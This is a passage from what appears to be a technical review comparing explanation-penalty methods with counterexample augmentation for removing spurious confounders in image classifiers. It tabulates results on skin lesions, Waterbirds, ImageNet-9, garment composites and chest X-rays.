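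The comparison includes a-ClArC, a form of augmentation that changes the network's activations instead of the image. It finds the direction in which activations differ between images with and without the confounder, then shifts the activations of all training images in that direction. This gives malignant lesions the activation pattern of a confounder that never appears beside them, which ordinary counterexamples do not do. The table gives percent accuracy on test images with the confounder inserted. The number before the slash is for band-aids, and the number after it is for text.

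| Network | No correction | RRR | CDEP | a-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.5 / 19.1 | 74.4 / 32.4 | 72.3 / 18.9 | 73.1 / 21.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 76.8 / 35.6 | 77.1 / 75.7 | 77.5 / 59.4 | 76.2 / 45.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 80.1 / 30.2 | 80.1 / 65.9 | not tested | 80.1 / 79.4 |

For band-aids, the differences are at most three points, and Pahde and colleagues give no spread between runs. For text, the differences are large but depend on the network. RRR leads a-ClArC by 30 points on ResNet-18 but trails it by 13.5 on EfficientNet-B0. Pahde and colleagues consider RRR the most consistent method. They modified it to penalize the alignment between the gradient and the mask, not the gradient's size, so a network cannot lower the penalty by shrinking all its gradients, as it can with the RRR that Heo and Ghitu and their colleagues tested.

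### Why the studies disagree

Rieger and colleagues found CDEP better than ERM and RRR much worse, Friedrich and colleagues found no gain from any method, and Heo and colleagues found gains from nearly every method. The choice of metric alone could explain much of this disagreement. The next table shows two more scores computed from Heo and colleagues' group accuracies, leaving out patched images. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on patch-free benign lesions and on cancers. Overall accuracy weights the two groups 80 to 20, which is roughly their proportions among patch-free images, so it is close to what Friedrich and colleagues measured.

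| Training | Worst group (%) | Balanced (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.9 | 67.8 | 60.6 |
| RRR | 60.2 | 65.2 | 66.3 |
| CDEP | 60.9 | 67.2 | 70.1 |
| PGD-Ex | 64.4 | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| PGD-Ex with RRR | 67.5 | 70.0 | 69.8 |

CDEP is well behind PGD-Ex on the worst group but ranks first on overall accuracy. RRR beats ERM on two measures but loses to it on balanced accuracy, where no method is more than about two points better than ERM. Class imbalance causes these reversals, because one percentage point on benign lesions counts four times as much towards overall accuracy as one on cancers. AUC avoids the problem because it does not depend on a decision threshold, but unfortunately only Rieger and colleagues used it to compare penalties.

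Pretraining also matters. Heo and colleagues suggest that CDEP did worse in their experiments because they used a small untrained network to keep the comparison fair, whereas Rieger and colleagues used a pretrained VGG16. A pretrained network starts with general features for colour and texture, so its last layers may only need to give less weight to the features that respond to patches. A small untrained network has to learn what a cancer looks like from about 1,700 training examples, and a penalty that also suppresses useful features does it more harm.

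With ordinary training and with every correction except RBR, Friedrich and colleagues' network classified 100% of its training images correctly but only about 88% of the patch-free test images. Many of its test errors probably come from memorizing individual training images, and reducing its use of the patch would not correct those.

Finally, the masks mark only the patches, but the archive contains other confounders. Friedrich and colleagues found from attribution maps that their RRR network had switched to using dark corners in the images, so they left ISIC out of their further tests. Rieger and colleagues roughly counted rulers in about 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. At those rates, a lesion beside a ruler is malignant about 23% of the time, more than twice the overall rate. Nauta and colleagues found a few cases where painting over a ruler made the network less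 likely to predict cancer.

Patch-free test images still contain other confounders, such as rulers, so a model can switch from relying on the patch to relying on a ruler without accuracy on these images revealing it. Pahde and colleagues added RRR penalties to a VGG16 one after another, for skin markings, band-aids and rulers. F1 rose from 60.5% to 64.0% on images with an inserted ruler and from 59.7% to 63.4% on images with an inserted band-aid. The gain for skin markings was under one point. F1 on the unaltered test images stayed at about 74%.

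## Results on Waterbirds and similar photographs

In Waterbirds, the confounder surrounds the object, unlike a corner square or coloured patch, so its mask has to follow the object's outline.

### How Waterbirds is built

Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and sorted them into landbirds and waterbirds. They pasted each bird onto a scene from Places, a collection of landscape and street photographs. The land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests, and the water scenes are oceans and natural lakes. The table shows the group sizes from *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) for the usual version and for a fully confounded one.

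| Images | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 95% version | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 |
| Training, 100% version | 3,694 | 0 | 0 | 1,101 |
| Test, both versions | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 |

Petryk and colleagues made the 100% version by regenerating the dataset with every bird on a matching background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, instead deleted the 240 mismatched images from the 95% version, so their network also trained on slightly fewer birds.

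Landbirds make up 78% of the test images, so overall accuracy depends mostly on them. With ordinary training on the 95% version, Roder and Schweighofer's network correctly classified 93.6% of all test images but only 74.9% of those in its worst group, which is usually waterbirds on land.

Some studies report accuracy on all mismatched test images together, which can hide the same problem. A network that correctly classified 95% of the landbirds on water and 55% of the waterbirds on land would score 86% on this measure.

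### Penalty and augmentation in one study

Most Waterbirds studies test either penalties or augmentation. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, tested both on the 95% version, using a pretrained variant of ResNet-50 and three runs per method. Their penalty squares the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to each background pixel. They chose this form because Ross and colleagues' original penalty performed poorly.

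Chang and colleagues made two kinds of extra image. The first, which they call "factual", keeps the bird and its label but changes the background, so it is a counterexample in Teso and Kersting's sense. The second, which they call "counterfactual", keeps the background and removes the bird. The loss on counterfactual images is −log(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of the original label, so training lowers that probability.

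| Training | Matching backgrounds (%) | Mismatched backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.4 ± 0.1 | 76.1 ± 0.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.4 ± 0.1 | 77.6 ± 0.9 |
| Bird kept, background of random noise | 98.4 ± 0.2 | 80.7 ± 0.2 |
| Bird kept, background pixels shuffled | 98.4 ± 0.0 | 79.6 ± 0.5 |
| Bird kept, adversarial background | 98.2 ± 0.1 | 69.3 ± 1.5 |
| Bird removed, hole filled with noise | 98.1 ± 0.1 | 73.2 ± 1.2 |
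| Bird removed, hole filled with grey | 96.0 ± 1.8 | 81.9 ± 4.9 |
| Bird removed, hole filled by a generative model | 95.2 ± 0.1 | 85.6 ± 0.3 |
| Noise background and generated filling | 94.8 ± 0.4 | 89.6 ± 0.7 |
| The same two with the penalty | 94.8 ± 0.1 | 90.6 ± 0.0 |

The penalty improves results on mismatched backgrounds by 1.5 points. Label smoothing, a general-purpose technique that softens the training labels and needs no masks, improves them by 2.6 points. Counterexamples with noise backgrounds score 3.1 points higher than the penalty, a gap of about six standard errors that is unlikely to be due to chance.

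The choice of filling matters more than the choice between penalty and augmentation. Training with three of the eight kinds of changed image made the network less accurate on mismatched backgrounds than training with ERM. The worst was the adversarial background, which comes from a one-step version of the search in PGD-Ex.

With only two classes, lowering the probability of "landbird" for an empty forest raises that of "waterbird", so the bird-free images push the network towards the reverse of the original pattern. With one such image per original, the two patterns roughly cancel. This would explain why the generated filling gains 9.5 points on mismatched backgrounds but loses 3.2 on matching ones. If the filling is easy to spot, a network could apply the reverse rule only where it detects the filling. This may be why noise fails here, although a grey box is just as easy to spot and helped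 on average.

Chang and colleagues also measured how well attribution maps separated the bird from the background, with a score where higher is better. On mismatched images, ERM scored 48.8 and the penalty scored 55.0. Raising λ from 10 to 1,000 increased the score to 57.7 but lowered accuracy to 72.4%, below ERM's. The generated filling had an accuracy of 85.6% but scored only 48.4. A cleaner map is therefore poor evidence that a network handles mismatched backgrounds better.

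### Natural backgrounds in the same study

Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet-9, about 45,000 photographs of objects in nine broad classes. Objects and backgrounds naturally go together in these photographs, without a planted confounder. One test set puts each object on a background from the next class in the list. On it, ERM scored 47.5%, training with the penalty scored 48.5 ± 1.4%, and training on counterexamples with shuffled background pixels scored 53.3 ± 0.7%.

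Not all of that gain comes from ignoring the background. The same counterexamples also raised accuracy on ordinary test images, from 82.0% to 83.5%, and Chang and colleagues suggest that extra images of the objects help the network learn the objects better. They also measured how much a new background raised the predicted probability of the class that background came from. The increase was 10.1 percentage points for ERM, 9.9 for the penalty and 9.2 for the counterexamples. Training on images with the object removed and the hole filled by a generative model reduced the increase further, to 7.4 points, but accuracy on the test was only 50.0%.

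Chang and colleagues' third dataset comes from wildlife cameras at fixed locations in the American Southwest, and the test uses locations absent from training. The penalty had the highest AUC of the single methods, 72.2 ± 1.1 against 70.2 ± 1.2 for ERM. The best augmentation was the adversarial background, which had been the worst choice on Waterbirds. It scored 71.9 ± 1.8, so the two approaches performed about equally. The dataset may put augmentation at a disadvantage, because the animals are often small and they had not adapted their generative model to such scenes.

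### Penalties without an augmentation baseline

Petryk and colleagues tested a gradient penalty on both versions of Waterbirds, with a pretrained ResNet-50 and ten runs. They prompted CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, with "a photo of a bird" and used its Grad-CAM map as a soft mask instead of the true bird outlines. The map has only 7 by 7 cells and sometimes misses the bird.

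The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 73.1% to 76.5% on the 95% version and from 34.3% to 56.7% on the 100% version. An attention branch network, which learns its attention map without any information about the bird's location, reached 65.0% and 41.6%. CLIP's contribution was to locate the bird. It can't have supplied much information about the two classes, since on its own it scored 43.5% on the worst group.

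The masks also determined which task the network learned. On the 100% version, Petryk and colleagues used maps of the background and scored the network on naming it. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 72.9% to 80.2%.

They tried other attribution methods on validation images from the 95% version. With the same CLIP maps, average accuracy over the two classes was 87.3% for the input-gradient penalty, 86.1% for supervising the attention branch and 84.4% for a Grad-CAM penalty. They give no spread for these figures. With a different version of CLIP, the gap between the input-gradient and Grad-CAM penalties narrowed to one point.

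Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, found the opposite order for a standard ResNet-50. They did four runs on the 100% version, with bounding boxes for a random 1% of the training images (about 48). Their main loss encourages positive attribution to fall inside the box. The table gives accuracy on the two groups that contradict the training pattern.

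| Network and place of the penalty | Landbirds on water (%) | Waterbirds on land (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no penalty | 39.6 ± 0.7 | 53.7 ± 2.1 |
| ResNet-50, input pixels | 42.4 ± 2.6 | 47.9 ± 3.5 |
| ResNet-50, final layer | 56.1 ± 7.0 | 60.7 ± 5.5 |
| B-cos, no penalty | 37.2 ± 0.2 | 43.4 ± 2.4 |
| B-cos, input pixels | 40.4 ± 1.0 | 56.1 ± 4.0 |

The final layer may have worked better because the pixel-level maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 are noisy. B-cos networks, which are designed to give clearer explanations, have less of this noise. Rao and colleagues report a 12.7-point improvement in the worst group for B-cos, but they treat waterbirds on land as the worst group throughout. Landbirds on water were harder for that network, and accuracy on them rose by only 3.2 points. Using the final layer of ResNet-50 improved accuracy on its lowest group by more than that, which is striking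 given how few boxes were used.

ISNet, which penalizes layer-wise relevance, has no Waterbirds result in this literature, but Bassi and colleagues tested it on other photographs with planted backgrounds. One experiment used a small set of pictures of three dog breeds, each paired with a circle, square or triangle in the background. They tested with the same pairings as in training, without shapes, and with shapes paired with the wrong breed. The table gives F1 averaged over the breeds.

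| Training | Shapes as in training | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| RRR | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| ISNet | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Background erased before classification | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

On test pictures without shapes, RRR and ISNet perform equally well, and both come close to the 0.56 of a network trained on pictures without shapes. When the shapes are misleading, RRR does worse than ISNet because it only weakened the network's dependence on them. ISNet does as well as a pipeline in which a second network cuts out the dog before classification. Like augmentation, that pipeline changes images, but it must change every new picture, whereas augmentation changes only the training set.

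In *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024) later trained a network to reproduce the relevance maps of a teacher network that already ignored the confounder. On COCO-on-Places, which pastes everyday objects onto scenes much as Waterbirds does with birds, accuracy fell by 4.4 points when the backgrounds no longer followed the training pattern, compared with 15.1 points when the network copied the teacher's internal features instead. They report that copying the maps also beat penalties on the background. However, the method requires a reliable teacher, which a developer with only masks doesn't have.

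### Swapped and generated backgrounds

Two augmentation studies from 2026 report much higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but neither includes an explanation penalty among its baselines.

Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, starts with 287 training images. One person marked the bird in each on a coarse 16-by-16 grid, which took just over four hours in total. A small network learns from these to find the bird in all the other images. A generative model fills in the background where each bird was, and the program pastes each bird onto a randomly chosen background, half of them from landbird images and half from waterbird images. It also rotates, resizes and moves the birds. The classifier trains only on these composites, not on the confounded originals.

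AutoBackSwap, using a pretrained ResNet-50, reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.0% on the 95% version and 92.2% on the 100% version over five runs. Roder and Schweighofer also reimplemented Chang and colleagues' two kinds of image, with true bird outlines and a newer generative model, and got 85.7% and 79.1%. Methods that rely on mismatched training images did much worse on the 100% version, which has none. Worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6% for Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training, and from 90.7% to 15.1% for a method that retrains the last layer on balanced groups.

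The quality of the generated filling mattered little. Replacing it with scrambled pixels or the image's average colour lowered the score by about two points. Bird masks that were too large and so left a rim of the original background around every bird also did little harm, but masks that cut off parts of the bird did a lot of harm. On Decoy MNIST, by contrast, counterexamples lost most of their benefit when half of the square kept its shade. A rim of forest is probably a much weaker cue than half a square of uniform grey.

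AutoBackSwap does not outperform Chang and colleagues' older method on every dataset. On a set of computer-generated vehicle images in which classes swap backgrounds at test time, worst-group accuracy was 9.5% for ERM, 87.2% for AutoBackSwap and 87.5% for the older method.

The other study, *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026), uses existing segmentation models to find the bird and a diffusion model to paint four new backgrounds around it. A ResNet-50 first learns, without class labels, to represent two versions of the same bird similarly. It then trains with Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group method, which requires a background label for every image.

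This procedure reached 92.5 ± 0.3% accuracy on the worst group over three runs, compared with 70.8% for ERM. The generated images and worst-group training reached 89.6% without the self-supervised stage. But the paper lists 91.6 ± 1.3% for worst-group training without generated images, so the backgrounds alone can't account for the result. Yadav and colleagues did not test the 100% version.

### Comparing across studies

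The first three rows of the next table are direct comparisons from Chang and colleagues, using their most accurate counterexample on each dataset. The other rows combine two papers, with the penalty result taken from Petryk and colleagues. Each paper's ERM result is in brackets. Values are percentages, except for the camera traps, where they are AUC. Every network is a ResNet-50 or a close variant.

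| Comparison | Test | Penalty (ERM) | Augmentation (ERM) | Runs | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same study | Waterbirds 95%, mismatched | 77.6 (76.1) | 80.7 (76.1) | 3 | nothing |
| Same study | ImageNet-9, next class's background | 48.5 (47.5) | 53.3 (47.5) | 3 | nothing |
| Same study | Camera traps, new locations | 72.2 (70.2) | 71.9 (70.2) | 3 | nothing |
| Across studies | Waterbirds 95%, worst group | 76.5 (73.1) | Chang's images: 85.7 (74.9) | 10 and 5 | masks, tuning |
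| Across studies | Waterbirds 95%, worst group | 76.5 (73.1) | AutoBackSwap: 93.0 (74.9) | 10 and 5 | masks, tuning, moved birds |
| Across studies | Waterbirds 95%, worst group | 76.5 (73.1) | Yadav and colleagues: 92.5 (70.8) | 10 and 3 | masks, tuning, group labels, pretraining |
| Across studies | Waterbirds 100%, worst group | 56.7 (34.3) | Chang's images: 79.1 (33.4) | 10 and 5 | masks, tuning, training set |
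| Across studies | Waterbirds 100%, worst group | 56.7 (34.3) | AutoBackSwap: 92.2 (33.4) | 10 and 5 | masks, tuning, training set, moved birds |

The cross-study gaps are several times larger than the direct ones, probably in part because of the other differences between the studies. For example, worst-group training scores 82.2% in Roder and Schweighofer's paper and 91.6% in Yadav and colleagues', on the same dataset with the same type of network. Roder and Schweighofer used overall validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, while the higher figure relies on group labels for validation as well as training. This 9.4-point difference is as large as the lead of Chang's images over the penalty on the 95% version.

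The 35-point gap between AutoBackSwap and the penalty on the 100% version is too large to dismiss in the same way, especially as the two ERM results are within a point of each other. But the gap is between two complete procedures, which also differ in how they locate the bird. The penalty used rough maps from CLIP, while AutoBackSwap used a detector trained on hand-marked birds. Training a penalty with the true outlines, which come with Waterbirds, would show how much of the gap is due to the masks.

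### What is lost between 95% and 100%

No study ran both approaches on both versions, so the evidence about which one loses more accuracy with a perfect confounder is also indirect. Petryk and colleagues tuned their settings on the 95% version and kept them for the 100% version, as did Roder and Schweighofer, so the drops in accuracy between versions are somewhat easier to compare than the scores. The table gives worst-group accuracy and includes Roder and Schweighofer's results for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

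| Network and study | Training | 95% version | 100% version | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Petryk and colleagues | ERM | 73.1 | 34.3 | 38.8 |
| | Gradient penalty | 76.5 | 56.7 | 19.8 |
| ResNet-50, Roder and Schweighofer | ERM | 74.9 | 33.4 | 41.5 |
| | Chang's images | 85.7 | 79.1 | 6.6 |
| | AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 92.2 | 0.8 |
| Vision transformer, Roder and Schweighofer | ERM | 63.1 | 21.4 | 41.7 |
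| | Chang's images | 78.5 | 45.5 | 33.0 |
| | AutoBackSwap | 90.8 | 89.8 | 1.0 |

On ResNet-50, the penalty loses more than either form of augmentation, but only half as much as ERM. It adds 22 points to ERM's score on the 100% version and 3 on the 95% version. Judging penalties only on the usual 95% version of Waterbirds therefore understates their value when no training image breaks the pattern.

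AutoBackSwap performs almost as well without the 240 mismatched images because it draws backgrounds equally from both classes either way. When those images are removed, a penalty leaves the background a perfect predictor of class in the training data, so it has to outweigh the classification loss, which favours using the background.

Training with Chang's images is an intermediate case, because the confounded originals stay in the training set and the added birds may appear against noise instead of the opposite kind of scene. It loses 33 points on the vision transformer, more than the penalty loses on ResNet-50. Roder and Schweighofer did not retune the methods for the transformer, so poor settings may be partly to blame, but augmentation evidently does not guarantee a small loss.

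## How the strength and type of the confounder change the ranking

The 95% and 100% versions of Waterbirds differ mainly in how often the background agrees with the label. Other datasets also differ in how much of the image the confounder fills and how easily a network learns it. Papers call a confounder "strong" for any of these three reasons, though a confounder that is strong in one sense can be weak in another.

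### Agreement, area and ease of learning

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls the agreement rate "predictivity" and the ease of learning "availability". In one experiment, each image contains a circle and a square whose colours depend on the class. When both colours predicted the class correctly 90% of the time, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as its size relative to the square increased. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the model favoured it even when the square was the better predictor. A large area can therefore make a confounder easier to learn.

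A high agreement rate can have the same effect. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the label. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) reports that a simpler confounder and a higher correlation both increase a model's reliance on the confounder and lower the loss on test data that follow the training pattern. We therefore can't tell from heavy reliance alone which property caused it.

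Some confounders are also easier to learn than others, even when they agree with the label equally often. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained networks on 1,000-image datasets in which the confounder agreed with the label 98% of the time. When the confounder was the brightness of a plain background, ERM's accuracy averaged 51.1% over the four groups of test images, about the same as guessing. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the confounder was the person's gender, which is a combination of many visual features, ERM's accuracy averaged 72.7%.

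### Garments on photographs

Dembinsky and colleagues vary the agreement rate and the type of confounder separately, and test both penalties and changed images. They randomly resize and rotate a Fashion-MNIST garment, then paste it at a random position on a small photograph from one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The network has to name the garment. The confounder is a coloured patch in the upper left corner, the class of the background photograph, or a colour cast over the whole image.

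Each training set has 20,000 images. The table shows how much evidence the confounder gives at each strength, assuming mismatches are spread evenly over the other nine classes.

| *p* | Training images that break the pattern | Odds of the matching class against any one other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 4,000 | 36 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 171 to 1 |

Dembinsky and colleagues test on 5,000 images with randomly assigned confounders. They use a ResNet18 trained from scratch and a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet. Each method adds one term, weighted by λ, to the classification loss and uses a mask *E* that marks the garment.

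Two of the terms change the input:

$$L_{\text{suff}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_e),y\big),\qquad L_{\text{unc}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_u),\,U\big)$$

The first, sufficiency, is the cross-entropy on a copy *x<sub>e</sub>* that keeps the garment and replaces everything else with the average background. The second, uncertainty, uses a copy *x<sub>u</sub>* in which a filled circle hides the garment. It measures how far the network's prediction is from *U*, which gives every class a probability of 0.1. It is zero when the prediction equals *U* and about 2.3 when the network gives one class all the probability.

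The other two terms constrain the attribution map ξ<sub>y</sub>, which is the absolute input gradient for the correct class, scaled so that its values add up to 1:

$$L_{\text{inv}}=\big\lVert \xi_y\odot(1-E)\big\rVert_1,\qquad L_{\text{align}}=1-\cos(\xi_y,E)$$

Invariance is the share of the attribution that falls outside the garment. Alignment also requires the map to match the garment's shape. For example, if all the attribution falls on one pixel of a garment that covers 100 pixels, the invariance term is zero but the alignment term is 0.9.

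As in ISNet, the scaling means that shrinking all the gradients does not lower the penalty, but increasing only the gradients on the garment does. Suppose the gradients add up to 1 on the garment and 1 outside it, so the invariance term is 0.5. If the total on the garment grows to 9, the term falls to 0.1, although the network is as sensitive to the background as before.

Foreground-only training resembles training on counterexamples with a randomized region, but it corrects the confounder less directly. Suppose *p* is 0.95 and every image gains one copy. If the copies have random patches, the patch agrees with the label in 52.5% of the enlarged training set. When the copies show only the garment, the patch still agrees with the label in 95% of the images that have a patch, so a network could use the patch when it is present and the garment otherwise. Results for foreground-only training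 may therefore understate what randomized patches would achieve.

### Accuracy by strength and type

On the random test set, the input-changing methods had average gains of up to 4.8 percentage points over ERM, while the attribution methods gained at most 1.6. Foreground-only training produced the clearest improvements, and the uncertainty term rarely helped. The difference between the two families therefore depends on foreground-only training, and changing the input is not enough by itself.

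Without a confounder, no method noticeably improved accuracy. Gains were small at weak correlations and largest at strong ones, where ERM loses the most accuracy. The gains grew partly because there was more lost accuracy to recover. A method that always recovered half of the lost accuracy would also gain more at *p* = 0.95 than at 0.5, without being any better suited to strong confounders.

The gap between the families depended on the type of confounder. Foreground-only training had its clearest advantage with patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, which a mask can separate from the garment. With colour casts, its gains were smaller and less consistent, and the attribution methods came closer to it. A foreground-only copy of a tinted image still contains a tinted garment, so the added loss does not discourage the network from using the tint. The attribution methods have the same problem,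 because a network can use the tint in the garment's own pixels.

The ERM results also show that a larger confounder is not always easier for a network to learn. As *p* rose, accuracy on the random test set fell most for patches and colour casts, even though the background photograph fills much more of the image than a patch does. A network can identify a patch by its colour, but it can use the background only after learning what ships or frogs look like.

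The ViT results follow the same pattern, but the ViT had less room to improve because its uncorrected accuracy was higher. For both networks, when accuracy on the random test set improved, accuracy on images that follow the training pattern often stayed the same or fell. This is expected, since the confounder is useful on those images.

The experiment may not have tested a strong enough penalty, because λ never exceeded 1 and the invariance term was sometimes 100 times smaller than the classification loss, especially for the ViT. Dembinsky and colleagues consider this range sufficient because small values of λ already changed the attribution maps and the effect then levelled off. But a change in the maps doesn't show that a larger λ would have left accuracy unchanged. The experiment also didn't test *p* above 0.95. On Waterbirds, a gradient penalty was much more useful at 100% agreement than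 at 95%, so the low figure of 1.6 points may not hold for a perfect confounder.

### A reversal on chest X-rays

The ranking depended on *p* in an earlier study of chest X-rays. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in images from two hospitals. In one version of the data, 90% of the training patients with the condition came from one hospital, and the test set reversed this pattern. In the other version, the hospital was uninformative in both the training and test sets. A second task was to detect pneumonia, with the direction of the X-ray beam as the confounder.

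The experiment compared RRR with GradMask, which penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask. A third method trained only on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, then classified ordinary images at test time. The table gives the AUC over ten runs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Training | Heart, *p* = 0.9 | Heart, *p* = 0.5 | Pneumonia, *p* = 0.9 | Pneumonia, *p* = 0.5 |
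|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.02 |
| RRR | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |
| GradMask | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |
| Shuffled surroundings | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.50 ± 0.02 |

With a strong confounder, shuffling had the highest average on both tasks. It was far ahead of RRR, but its lead over GradMask was small compared with the variation between runs. With an uninformative confounder, shuffling came last on both tasks and did no better than chance on pneumonia.

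Shuffling probably did harm in that case because it replaced the original images. The network lost any useful information outside the mask and was never trained on an ordinary X-ray. The pneumonia masks may have added to the problem because they are boxes around signs of disease, so the shuffled content may have differed between healthy and diseased images. Dembinsky and colleagues keep the original images in training, which may be why foreground-only training had little effect on their clean data. A developer who isn't sure that a confounder matters therefore has a reason to add changed images to the originals rather than replace them.

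### Generated counterexamples with few exceptions

Bender and colleagues tested their method, CFKD, on only 1,000 images with a strong confounder, at a correlation of 0.96. CFKD uses a generative model to make counterexamples and a teacher to label them. With two equally common classes and an evenly divided confounder, a correlation of *r* corresponds to an agreement rate of (1 + *r*)/2, so a correlation of 0.96 means 98% agreement and is not the same as a *p* of 0.96.

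Delzer and Bender's follow-up study uses that agreement rate, so 16 of its 800 training images break the pattern, eight in each class. The study also adds asymmetric versions, in which the confounder is evenly split in one class and 98% one-sided in the other. The patches in the skin-lesion archive are similarly one-sided.

The closest method to an explanation penalty in both studies is RR-ClArC, which adds the loss

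$$L_{\text{RR}}=\big(\nabla_a\,[m\cdot f(a)]\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here *a* is the activations in one layer, *f*(*a*) is the class scores computed from them, and *m* weights the classes. The vector *v* is the direction in which activations differ between images with and without the confounder. Like RRR, the method squares a gradient, but it penalizes sensitivity along *v* instead of at masked pixels. It requires labels showing which images contain the confounder, but not where the confounder is.

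The table shows the percent accuracy Delzer and Bender report, averaged over the four groups, with the symmetric version before the slash and the asymmetric version after it.

| Task and confounder | ERM | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1 / 68.1 | 79.6 / 92.4 | 94.5 / 91.5 |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | 51.3 / 59.4 | 68.7 / 80.5 | 79.6 / 86.6 |
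| Blond hair; gender | 72.7 / 76.2 | 74.5 / 78.6 | 79.1 / 87.2 |
| Cancer in tissue; colour cast from the hospital | 55.3 / 75.4 | 81.3 / 75.1 | 78.7 / 75.4 |

CFKD leads by at least four points in five of the eight cases. It also leads on a dataset of ovarian follicles, where size is naturally correlated with growth stage, scoring 83.9% against 79.8% for RR-ClArC and 72.5% for ERM. Delzer and Bender found no consistent difference in how well the methods worked on symmetric and asymmetric confounders. They corrected a single trained network per dataset and did not report variation between runs, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

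The hospital's colour cast is the only confounder for which generated counterexamples have no real advantage. Dembinsky and colleagues also found a smaller gap for colour casts, but their explanation does not apply here, because CFKD doesn't need a mask to separate the tint from the tissue. In the asymmetric version, neither CFKD nor RR-ClArC improved on ERM. Retraining the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, without altering images or penalizing explanations, reached 81.8%.

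CFKD and RR-ClArC differed in the information they had as well as in how they used it. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on data without the confounder, so it had far more knowledge than a mask contains. RR-ClArC had correct labels for the confounder, but Delzer and Bender had to choose its settings with only two validation images in each of the smallest groups. The results therefore support using counterexamples with a very good teacher, and only indirectly support using counterexamples made from masks.

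These results do show that generated images have to change what the classifier relies on. Bender and colleagues also used their diffusion model to vary training images without taking this into account. Average group accuracy stayed at the ERM level on three of five datasets and rose by less than four points on the squares dataset, where CFKD raised it by 43.

As Bender and colleagues raised the correlation, the accuracy of ERM and RR-ClArC fell sharply, while CFKD's stayed almost constant on the squares and fairly stable on the smiling faces. CFKD still worked at perfect correlation. RR-ClArC could not run at that level because estimating *v* requires a class with images both with and without the confounder, and no such class existed. Mask-based penalties do not have this limit, as RRR's success on Decoy MNIST shows.

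CFKD also improved accuracy when there was no correlation. Bender and colleagues infer that it passes on knowledge about other, unknown confounders. Some of its gain at high correlation may also come from this knowledge rather than from removing the planted confounder.

Pretraining reduced the gains. On the tissue images, CFKD raised the accuracy of a network trained from scratch from 55.3% to 78.7%, but a fine-tuned model pretrained on tissue images improved only from 67.9% to 70.6%. The pretrained model was more accurate before correction, as the ViT was on garments, but here it was less accurate afterward.

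### More data with and without exceptions

At a fixed correlation of 0.96, CFKD performed well with only 1,000 images. ERM and RR-ClArC did poorly with few images and improved faster as the number grew, but they remained behind. One reason may be that a larger dataset contains more images that break the pattern, which gives a network more examples from which to learn the intended feature. At 98% agreement, 800 images include 16 of these exceptions and 8,000 include 160.

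When the confounder agrees with the label in 100% of training images, collecting more data adds no exceptions. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, tested this case with simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones. In the confounded version, every fox image has a square in the top left corner and every cat image has one in the top right. The masks mark a part of the head that distinguishes the two animals. The input-gradient penalty follows Ross and colleagues, with λ set to 0.001 so that the two loss terms are similar in size. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on test images without squares, with 30 models trained per setting.

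| Training images | ERM, no squares | Penalty, no squares | ERM, squares | Penalty, squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59.4 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 57.3 |
| 100 | 62.1 | 60.1 | 57.0 | 60.1 |
| 500 | 75.4 | 78.5 | 61.1 | 56.1 |
| 1,000 | 83.7 | 81.5 | 60.1 | 60.5 |

Without squares in the training data, ERM gained 24 points as the training set grew from 50 to 1,000 images, but it gained nothing when squares were present. With 50 images, the squares made little difference because the network had barely learned to recognise heads. With 1,000 images, they lowered ERM's score by 23.6 points, and the penalty recovered only 0.4 of those points.

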